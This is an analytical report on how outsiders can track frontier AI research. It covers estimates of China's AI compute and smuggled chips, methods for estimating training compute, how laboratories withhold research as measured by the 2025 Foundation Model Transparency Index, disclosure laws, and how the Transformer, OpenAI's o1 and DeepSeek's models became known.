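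ChinaTalk made a broader count in April 2026. The table below adds up its categories one at a time and compares the running total with Epoch AI's world figure of 20 million.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Running total as a share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 2.3% |
| Huawei's chips | 701,000 | 5.8% |
| Other Chinese companies' chips | 203,000 | 6.8% |
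| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 9.1% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 14.2% |

The second row is close to Epoch AI's "just over 5%", and the fourth is close to its 10% for chips located in China. Customs records may include some smuggled chips, since a Chinese importer may declare servers that left another country illegally. Using Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling would make the last row about 15%. Most of the disagreement comes from whether one counts chips by ownership, location or access, and access matters most for research.

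80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says the United States has about 16 times China's computing power, while Epoch AI's figures for where computing power is located give a ratio of seven. The higher ratio would fit a comparison by ownership if American companies owned about 80% of the world's computing power and Chinese companies 5%.

ChinaTalk also estimated China's compute from the work its chips must be doing, and again got 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The agreement is limited support for that figure, because the second estimate depends on the share of chips assumed to be in use. The workloads needed only about 558,000 chips, and the article assumed that 20% of all Chinese chips are working at any moment. Assuming 10% would have given 5.6 million, and 30% would have given 1.9 million.

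These shares also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If all of them arrived and averaged one H100-equivalent each, they would increase ChinaTalk's count of what Chinese companies legally owned, excluding the smaller Chinese chipmakers, by more than three-quarters.

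By November, ChinaTalk estimated with a new model that China rented about a fifth of its compute abroad, down from more than a third in April. The rented amount had not shrunk, but ChinaTalk's estimate of roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents implies a total of about 6 million, twice the April count. Some of that increase must come from the change of model. On 16 November the US government issued a rule requiring licences to supply overseas data centres that rent more than a small amount of compute to Chinese companies, so the rented share could soon fall further.

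### Estimating smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is slightly more computing power than xAI was using at the time.

Epoch AI approached the number from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it collected indictments and press investigations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, and increased it for smuggling that nobody had noticed. To take round numbers, if half of the 300,000 reached China and investigators had found a quarter of all the smuggling, the true total would be

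300,000 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 600,000.

Epoch AI's full simulation of the export side gave a median of 530,000. For the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and got 700,000.

Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling depends heavily on its assumption that investigators find a quarter of it. Nobody has measured that share for chips, and Epoch AI based its figure partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the range as 10–80% in one place and 10–60% in another.

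Trade records offer a separate check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs offices classify goods differently and make mistakes, but the gap is large. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, also used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to find that some restricted chips had probably reached Chinese universities.

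### How much compute went into one model

Many developers no longer publish the training compute of their models, so outsiders have to estimate it. If they know the hardware and how long the training took, they can calculate

training compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that they actually achieve. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

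Suppose Huawei used the whole of Horinger for a single training run of 90 days. (There is no evidence that it has.) Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the site a peak of 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second with 8-bit numbers. Developers often train with more precise 16-bit numbers, which halves the speed to 0.8 × 10²⁰. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and 40% is a reasonable guess for utilisation, so the run would use

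0.8 × 10²⁰ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is two and a half times California's threshold for a frontier model. But if the site had only 36,000 H100-equivalents, ran at 20% and trained for 60 days, the result would be about 4 × 10²⁵. If it had 141,000, ran at 50% and trained for 120 days, the result would be about 7 × 10²⁶. All these inputs are plausible, and the highest estimate is almost 20 times the lowest.

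Another method uses the design of the model and the amount of training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 80 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, about the same as the imaginary run at Horinger. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count. Anyone can count the parameters of a model with open weights, but the developer may still keep the amount of data secret. The formula also leaves out the compute a model uses to generate practice answers in reinforcement learning.

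When a company discloses neither its hardware nor its model's design, benchmark scores may be the only evidence of the model's training compute. An analyst can fit a line relating compute to scores for models whose training compute is known, then use it to estimate the new model's compute from its score. The estimate is rough, and it assumes that the new model gained about as much ability from its compute as the others did.

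When analysts infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, the estimate is not evidence that compute explains the scores, because it already assumes that relationship. If a laboratory secretly found a way to get the same performance with a tenth of the compute, this method would overestimate its compute tenfold, and the breakthrough would look like an ordinary large training run. Studies of whether ideas or chips are driving progress should leave such estimates out, or at least mark them separately. DeepSeek's low-cost training drew so much attention partly because the company published its own figures.

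### Could a large project stay hidden?

An organisation building a new data centre for a secret project would have trouble hiding the construction. At Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025, so anybody watching had 20 months' notice. Construction can go faster. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* describes Al Jazeera's analysis of satellite images of a site in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. In July 2025 the site was farmland and a small village. About 15 months later the developer had handed over a first phase of roughly 200 megawatts.

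Leaks can come even earlier, revealing a data centre's size, chip supplier and purpose before it opens. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, Bloomberg reported on DeepSeek's planned site in Ulanqab more than a year before it could open. TechNode (2026) adds that DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 Huawei chips there for inference, with no current plans for training. DeepSeek has not confirmed the project.

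Chip purchases leave records with the seller. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia inventoried the company's sites, it found equipment equivalent to only 86,000. The missing 50,000 became one of the largest cases in Epoch AI's estimate. Selling to a front company can hide the buyer for a while, but not the purchase itself. Released models may also contain evidence of the hardware used to develop them. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that six leading Chinese models carry traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese laboratories could only rent or smuggle.

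Chip supply also limits how large a hidden Chinese project could be. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because of a shortage of fast memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Estimates of China's compute are uncertain enough that they could miss a whole frontier laboratory. ChinaTalk's 90% range for April 2026 ran from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. That range spans 3 million, more than OpenAI's estimated compute. Federal Reserve (2026) staff therefore treat the verified Chinese systems in their data as a lower bound. Worldwide, Epoch AI's directory of individual data centres still covered less than half of AI compute in early 2026.

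There seems to be no well-tested figure for the chance of detecting a secret project. Epoch AI's 25% refers to the share of smuggled chips that investigators find, but it can be used to illustrate how several signs combine. Suppose construction, power, chip purchases, staff and leaks each had a 25% chance of exposing a project, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. In practice the signs are linked, which would lower the figure. An organisation careful enough to buy chips through a front company would probably also disguise the building and choose its staff carefully. The figure would be higher for a very large project, because more people would know about it and more equipment would have to move.

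Detection may also come late. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat smuggler reveals earlier shipments, so investigators may learn in 2026 about chips that arrived in 2024. An outsider trying to follow current research would have had an inaccurate picture for those two years. Checks built into the chips could shorten the delay. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) discusses a CSET study of ways to verify a chip's location, which might reveal that it had left its declared site but would not reveal what it was calculating.

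That is why the easiest place to hide a large project is probably inside a large company. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind used one of those runs for a secret method, the company would need no new building, chips or power contract. A few colleagues might notice that a team had stopped talking about its work, and one of them might leave for a rival, but satellite images would show no change.

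A new idea may need much less than that. The American rule on rented compute applies only above about 760 H100-equivalents. Running 760 H100s for a month at 40% utilisation gives about 8 × 10²³ operations, which is under 1% of California's threshold. Those chips would be about 0.04% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but they are enough to try many ideas on small models. If one works, the laboratory will probably want to test it on a larger scale, and only then might the extra compute become noticeable. By then its researchers could have known about the result for months, and from outside the larger test would still look like a company buying more chips, as they all are.

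## What laboratories withhold

Nobody outside the laboratories can measure what share of frontier research goes unpublished, because only the laboratories know how much research they do. A laboratory that publishes 50 results a year would have the same list of publications whether it withheld another 50 (half of its work) or another 5,000 (99%). Even an insider would struggle to count the unpublished results, because they would have to decide whether to include an experiment that failed in one afternoon.

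Outsiders can, however, record which facts developers leave out when they release a model, as Stanford HAI did for notable models. In its original count for 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of 95 models and released it as open source for four. The other 11 had restrictive licences or an unclear status. Without the training code, which is the set of programs that turns data into a trained model, another team can't repeat the training exactly, even with the same data and chips.

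OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped publishing parameter counts, amounts of training data and training times for several of their largest models. The largest published parameter counts have stayed at about one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks models have probably kept growing and that the biggest ones are missing from the data.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

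The most detailed audit of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release.

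The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven agreed. One that declined said it was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. The researchers gathered evidence on six more companies from public documents, with help from an AI agent. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 questions per company and missed information that people had found on eight. A company can therefore score low because it disclosed little or because nobody found what it disclosed.

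Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They then sent the scores to the companies, whose corrections and new disclosures raised the average by almost ten points, to 40.69 out of 100. The table gives each company's total and the percentage of points it earned in four areas.

| Company | Model | Total | Acquiring data | Compute | Model information | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
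| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | 58% | 100% | 75% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 92% | 22% | 75% | 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | 25% | 0% | 25% | 60% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 33% | 11% | 0% | 20% |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | 17% | 11% | 0% | 40% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 17% | 44% | 75% | 20% |
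| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | 33% | 22% | 75% | 20% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | 17% | 11% | 75% | 0% |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

The totals for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can be calculated from their 2024 scores and the changes since then, and Writer's from the average. Writer and AI21 Labs sell language models to businesses, and Midjourney makes an image generator.

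A company's total score is a poor measure of how much it reveals about its research, because every question counts equally. All 13 companies earned a point for publishing their terms of use, the same credit given for revealing training compute. OpenAI beat DeepSeek by three points overall, mostly by describing risks, safeguards and rules for users, but DeepSeek revealed far more about how it built its models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing the resources behind their models.

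The average was 58 in 2024. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) rightly advises caution in comparing the two scores, because the criteria changed. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and many of the revised ones are stricter. The list of companies changed too. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49, so roughly two-thirds of the overall fall came from scoring different companies.

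Some companies clearly became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Stricter questions alone can't explain drops that large, although Mistral had also stopped preparing its own report. The new criteria could easily explain Anthropic's drop of five points and Google's of six.

In October 2026, the latest edition of the index was still the third, which covers each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Its indicators cover whether a company has published a roadmap for upcoming models, features or products, and how much compute it used, including experiments. But they don't cover what the company's internal models can already do or what its failed experiments found. A company could therefore score 100 without revealing how good its best unreleased model was.

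### Methods, failures, data, compute and internal models

Compute is the hardest thing for laboratories to hide, since outsiders can estimate it from chips, power and buildings. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute behind their final training runs, but analysts have rough figures for many other models. Outsiders have less evidence about training data. IBM was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data, and the only one to describe its training data well enough for others to reproduce it.

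Training methods are easier to keep secret because people can seldom tell from a finished model which method produced it. About half of the companies described the stages of training and the purpose of each, fewer than in earlier editions. Even a full list of stages may leave out the details that made them work, such as how the team chose practice problems or ordered the training data.

Outsiders see almost nothing of failed experiments. University researchers seldom publish failures either, so this isn't all deliberate secrecy, but frontier laboratories run many experiments that nobody else can afford. IBM's accounts, a rare source of figures, show that the company spent about $10 million on one of its small Granite models: $4 million on processing data, $2 million on searching for good training settings, $2 million on the final pre-training run, and $2 million on later training and related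 experiments. Only a fifth of the money went on the final pre-training run, and the search for settings must have produced many models that IBM threw away. If the proportions are similar at a frontier laboratory, most of what its researchers learn never appears in a product.

Companies can also keep whole models secret. Seven of the 13 companies described the stages of their release process. Google, for instance, says that it may test a model internally, then give it to trusted testers and then to a small share of users. Outsiders can learn from this that only Google's staff have a model at first, but not for how long.

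### Google DeepMind's publication rules

The best testimony about withheld research concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had toughened its internal review of papers and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which quotes the newspaper. One current researcher told the newspaper that they could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer papers now.

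In *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*, the Egyptian news site El Balad reports that seven current and former researchers described the stricter process. Three former researchers said DeepMind had become reluctant to share work that rivals could exploit or that made its Gemini models look bad. DeepMind reportedly blocked one paper suggesting that Gemini was less capable or less safe than GPT-4, and blocked another, about security flaws in ChatGPT, because it might have looked like an attack on OpenAI. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also mentions research unflattering to either company.

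According to Nolan, DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. Neither statement contradicts the embargo. A person close to the company also told the newspaper that DeepMind did not block security research but followed responsible disclosure, which means giving a developer time to fix a flaw before making it public. That would justify delaying the ChatGPT paper until OpenAI had fixed the flaws, but not blocking it permanently.

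The researchers' accounts are good evidence of a policy, because several people described it and the company did not deny it. They are weaker evidence that DeepMind was withholding a breakthrough. Both blocked papers seem to have been about weaknesses in existing models, and nobody has said how many papers the embargo has delayed or what was in them.

Six months is still a long time in this field. If the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the American ones, a method that DeepMind embargoes for six months will become public when Chinese labs have almost caught up with the models that first used it. Outsiders also wait longer than the embargo. A team that finds something in January might need three months to confirm it and write the paper, and another month for review. A six-month embargo would then delay publication until November.

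Some relevant testimony may never become public. Some of DeepMind's British staff signed contracts that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who left in October 2026, posted the clause online. Google told staff that month that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and said in November that new contracts no longer restrict staff after they leave. Existing contracts have not changed.

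British law already voids such a clause where it would stop protected whistleblowing, but one employee thought its real purpose was intimidation. The clause covers criticism, not technical secrets, but it may help explain why most people who talk about the publication rules do so anonymously.

### OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the new laboratories

OpenAI had stopped describing its flagship models in detail two years before DeepMind tightened its rules. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI does publish tests of its models' risks. It was one of four companies in the index that both tested for risks before release and published the results at the time, along with Anthropic, IBM and AI21 Labs.

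Anthropic earned all but two of the points that OpenAI earned in the index, and 13 that OpenAI did not. The two it missed were for a scheme that rewards people for finding flaws and a policy on keeping users' data. Anthropic has also published an analysis of what people use Claude for, based on a million conversations, and it publishes a lot of research on how models work inside. It reveals much less about training. All three of its points for resources came from describing how it acquired data.

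Meta used to publish more than any other large American company. Among the six companies in every edition of the index, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023. By 2025 Meta ranked last and OpenAI second to last. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 without a technical report, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). A year later it made Muse Spark a closed model. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers complained it had broken a public commitment.

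The index does not cover the newest laboratories, because it leaves out companies that released no foundation model that year. Thinking Machines Lab has published technical articles on its website, including one on why language models give different answers to the same question. Safe Superintelligence has published almost nothing about its research. A laboratory with no product has no users to inform and no release that people expect it to report on, so it can stay silent without breaking any custom.

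### How open are Chinese laboratories?

Chinese companies have a reputation for openness, largely because of DeepSeek. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and disclosed how long the final training run took, what hardware it used, who provided that hardware, and how the company divided its computing power internally. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed none of these details for their models. DeepSeek has also published training methods, including GRPO.

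DeepSeek and Alibaba nevertheless scored only 32 and 26 in the index, mostly because they reveal little about risks and what happens after release. Neither publishes its thresholds for judging a model too dangerous to release. An outsider trying to follow research would rank them higher than the index does, while a regulator worried about misuse might rank them lower.

Other Chinese companies have disclosed less or did not take part in the index. Zhipu AI didn't answer the invitation, and Baidu and 01.AI declined it. Alibaba, like ByteDance, keeps some of its best models closed, including Qwen3-Max (its largest model of 2025) and Qwen 3.6 Plus (2026).

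Chinese companies had not generally retreated from openness by the autumn of 2026, despite Alibaba's decision. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI all released the weights of their leading models that year. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and that Chinese companies built seven of those eight. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many companies' models, so its customers are people who like to compare models, and closed models are probably more popular elsewhere. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also campaigns for open software.

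Chinese laboratories may be open partly because they are behind. A company that trails the leaders has fewer secrets worth protecting, and giving away a model brings it users, reputation and recruits that it would struggle to win otherwise. If so, a Chinese laboratory that took the lead might start to publish less, as American ones did when their models became valuable. This change would be hard to spot at first, because the company could keep releasing good open models while it kept its best one private.

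### What open weights leave out

Open weights let outsiders examine a model's design, but they don't include the training data, failed experiments or the reasons for the developer's choices. They also don't show whether the developer trained the model on a rival model's answers, which is one reason accusations of copying are hard to settle.

Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the information about training data that the open-source definition requires. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, asks for enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Some projects come close, such as Apertus, a model for which a Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code. Apertus was presumably not among the 16. Neither it nor the Allen Institute for AI's fully open Olmo models are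 frontier models.

Stanford CRFM's website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the five developers with open weights outscored the eight with closed weights in every part of the index. The open developers' total scores average 50, and the closed developers' average 35. But this lead depends heavily on IBM, without which the open average drops to 39. Even with IBM included, the median open developer scored 32, five points below the closed median. Whether a company releases its weights is therefore a poor guide to whether it will answer other questions.

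### Reasons for secrecy

The most obvious reason laboratories withhold research is competition. A laboratory may pay for hundreds of failed experiments before it finds a training method that works, and if it publishes the method, its rivals can use it without paying for those experiments. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies also hide details of their compute because they see their investment in it as an advantage.

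Companies disclose little about their training data largely because of the legal risk. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, and a full list of training sources would show other copyright holders whether they had grounds to sue. Publishing risks can also create legal exposure. If a company writes that its model might cause a particular harm, someone who suffers that harm can quote the document in court. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, which also serve as good advertising, but only four published tests of the risks at release.

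Fear of misuse is a good reason to withhold some details, such as exactly how a tester got a model to help with a biological weapon. Some people also want laboratories to keep new training methods secret because publishing them would help everyone build more powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them. But fear of misuse does not explain why companies hide how much data they used or what language it was in. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 60% on risks and zero on compute, whereas we would expect them to be most guarded about dangerous abilities if misuse were their main concern.

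Companies also cite security, since describing how they protect a model might help a thief. Wan and colleagues think a company can describe its protections in general terms with little or no downside, and eight of the 13 companies did so. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had given security as a reason for not answering other questions.

Wan and colleagues argue that transparency is mostly a matter of choice, because IBM could answer almost every question while others in the same industry answered almost none. The comparison does show that a company can answer them without great difficulty if it wants to, but it isn't quite fair to the frontier laboratories. IBM sells small models to businesses that want to know where the data came from, so openness helps its sales, and its methods are probably of less interest to rivals. OpenAI would reveal much more by answering the same questions.

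### What secrecy costs

One consequence is that outsiders can't check most of the companies' test results. Only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so outsiders can't tell how far a good score reflects memorization. Investors, customers and forecasters rely on these scores.

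Secrecy about data also prevents copyright holders from checking whether companies respected their wishes, and privacy regulators from judging whether a model learned from sensitive information, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) point out in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

The harm to science is harder to measure. When several laboratories secretly pursue the same bad idea, each has to find out for itself that it doesn't work. University researchers choose their problems without knowing which ones a company has already solved. A company that publishes can also gain from what others do with its ideas. After DeepSeek published GRPO, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published improvements to it, which DeepSeek was free to use.

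Secrecy can also make it harder to hire. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki tracked in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Nolan reports. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%. Well-funded new competitors must account for much of that fall. But according to El Balad, one former DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was the end of a research career.

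The leading American companies hire from one another constantly, and researchers carry ideas with them when they move. This limits the duplication that secrecy causes among those companies. A university, a regulator or a small laboratory in another country gains little from it.

### What the law makes visible

Governments have begun to require some disclosure, but most of the new rules are about safety and copyright. They were not designed to help anyone follow research, and some of the most useful information goes only to officials.

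| Rule or pledge | What the public can see | What only officials or evaluators can see |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026 | The developer's safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model at release | Regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models used internally, and reports of serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The developer's safety framework | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |
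| European Union's AI Act, for general-purpose models since August 2025 | A summary of the training data | Technical documents on request, including the model's design and training compute |
| Pledges to embed evaluators, September 2026 | Whatever the evaluators may publish | Internal models and safety practices, depending on the terms |

The Californian rule about internal use is the most relevant to hidden research. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and state officials may learn through it about a risky model while only the developer's staff are using it. But the officials receive a summary of the risks, not an account of how the model works. The public reports needn't describe training methods either, and companies can remove trade secrets from them. A separate Californian law requires developers to post a general description of their training data.

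In Europe, a company must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ operations of training compute. That could alert officials to a large model well before its release. But the law mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission might never learn of a model that stays inside an American laboratory.

Developers have been slow to publish the required summaries of their training data. By March 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues could find none from the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. They found five from others and judged all but the one for Microsoft's Phi model good enough. The summary for Apertus, a small public project, got top marks throughout, so a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can presumably write one too. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, and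 models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This gave the large companies some excuse for waiting, but not for models they released after August 2025.

Independent evaluators working inside the laboratories could learn more than any of these laws would reveal. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to control the pace of frontier development and committed his company to hosting such evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators could see models months before release and might learn which methods produced them, but they would almost certainly have to keep the methods confidential. The public would know that the laboratories were under independent scrutiny but would be no better able to tell which one was ahead.

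Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a more limited form of access that month, in which an American-led standards body would test frontier models before release. According to Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate*, developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and passing the tests might later become compulsory. When reviewers receive a model, the company's own staff may already have been using it for half a year.

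## Five breakthroughs and when outsiders learned of them

Disclosure audits and accounts of publication rules show what laboratories tend to withhold, but not how long they keep a particular result private. Five well-documented cases can help show this. In two of them, the Transformer and DeepSeek's models, the researchers published their methods before most people noticed the work.

### The Transformer

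Eight researchers developed the Transformer at Google, mostly in California, as a better way to translate text. Earlier systems read a sentence one word at a time, which made training slow because a chip had to finish one word before it could start the next. The Transformer processes all the words together and calculates how much attention each should pay to the others:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

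Every word has three lists of numbers, called its query (Q), key (K) and value (V). Multiplying the queries by the keys measures how relevant the words are to each other. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the results from growing too large. The softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to one, and the output for each word is a weighted average of the values. Nearly all of this is matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very fast, so developers could later build very large models this way.

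Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) posted *Attention Is All You Need* on 12 June 2017. Their system, trained for three and a half days on eight chips, beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than two points on BLEU, the usual score for translations. It is hard to say when they knew it worked. Steven Levy reports in *Wired* (2024) that one author, Jakob Uszkoreit, was pursuing the central idea well before the team formed, and that the team was still running experiments just before the conference deadline in May. The lag between convincing results and publication was probably a few weeks, and at most a few months.

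Google also released the code and wrote a blog post about the method. The conference assigned the paper a poster, the ordinary format, but specialists crowded around it in December. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI later said he had seen the paper's importance the day after it appeared. OpenAI released its first GPT model, a Transformer trained to predict text, in June 2018, and Google released BERT that October. Most people outside the field had no reason to care until ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

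Anyone could read about the Transformer in 2017, but the paper presented it as a method for translation, and few readers guessed how much else it could do. Even three years later, a survey of AGI projects excluded Google Brain.

### OpenAI's reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI, in San Francisco, trained its o1 models to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the full o1 solved 74% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. o1's results improved with more training and with more time to think about each question, which gave developers a second way to improve a model by using more computing power.

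Outsiders had heard about the work almost ten months earlier. On 22 November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman, Reuters reported that staff had written to the board about a possible breakthrough. Some of them thought a project called Q* could be a step towards AGI, although it reportedly did mathematics only at the level of a schoolchild. A source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter. When The Verge asked Altman about Q*, he declined to comment on "that unfortunate leak", which more or less confirmed that the leak was real. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry.

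There were less dramatic signs before the leak. In May 2023 OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which described training a model to judge each step of a solution, not only the final answer. That July, Noam Brown, who had built programs that play poker and Diplomacy, announced that he was joining OpenAI to generalize the planning methods behind them. He suggested that some answers could be worth producing even if they cost a thousand times more. His announcement outlined o1's approach well, 14 months before outsiders could use the model.

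The leak revealed much less about the method. Many people guessed from the name that Q* searched through a tree of possible steps, as chess programs do. OpenAI has never fully described how it trained o1, so these guesses about Q* may have been partly right. But when DeepSeek built its own reasoning model, it tried tree search and a model that judged individual steps, and neither worked well enough to use. A laboratory that relied on the rumours and OpenAI's 2023 paper could easily have wasted months.

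Other companies caught up quickly after OpenAI released o1-preview in September. DeepSeek previewed R1-Lite ten weeks later, Alibaba released a reasoning model the following week, and Google followed in December. These companies could not train on o1-preview's full reasoning because OpenAI hid it, partly for competitive reasons. Some of them had probably started work on reasoning models before September, perhaps because of the leak, so the gap between releases doesn't measure how long their models took to develop.

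### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, released its general model V3 on 26 December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, each with a technical report and open weights. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had expected. The V3 report had been public for a month, and the training method GRPO for almost a year.

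Specialists had noticed V3's low cost at once. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote on the day of its release that DeepSeek had trained it on "a joke of a budget". By late January, R1 also seemed to match o1, and DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart. The market may have been reacting to R1, which was only a week old, but the cost figure that alarmed investors most was V3's, which had been public since Christmas.

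That figure was $5.576 million. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China, and DeepSeek priced each hour at $2. Outsiders can check whether the hours are plausible. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main training run needed about

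6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

An H800 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At full speed, the 2.66 million hours DeepSeek reported for this run would allow 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the chips would have achieved about 34% of their peak. DeepSeek did much of the work with faster 8-bit numbers, so utilisation would be somewhere between 17% and 34%. Any figure in that range would be believable for a real training run.

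The dispute was mostly about what the figure should include. DeepSeek stated in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The rental price also didn't cover salaries or the purchase of chips. SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, nearly 300 times DeepSeek's figure. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that V3 was roughly in line with the usual fall in costs. These figures are compatible, because a company may need a billion dollars' worth of equipment and hundreds of experiments before it can do a successful run for $6 million. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that turning V3's base model into R1 had cost another $294,000.

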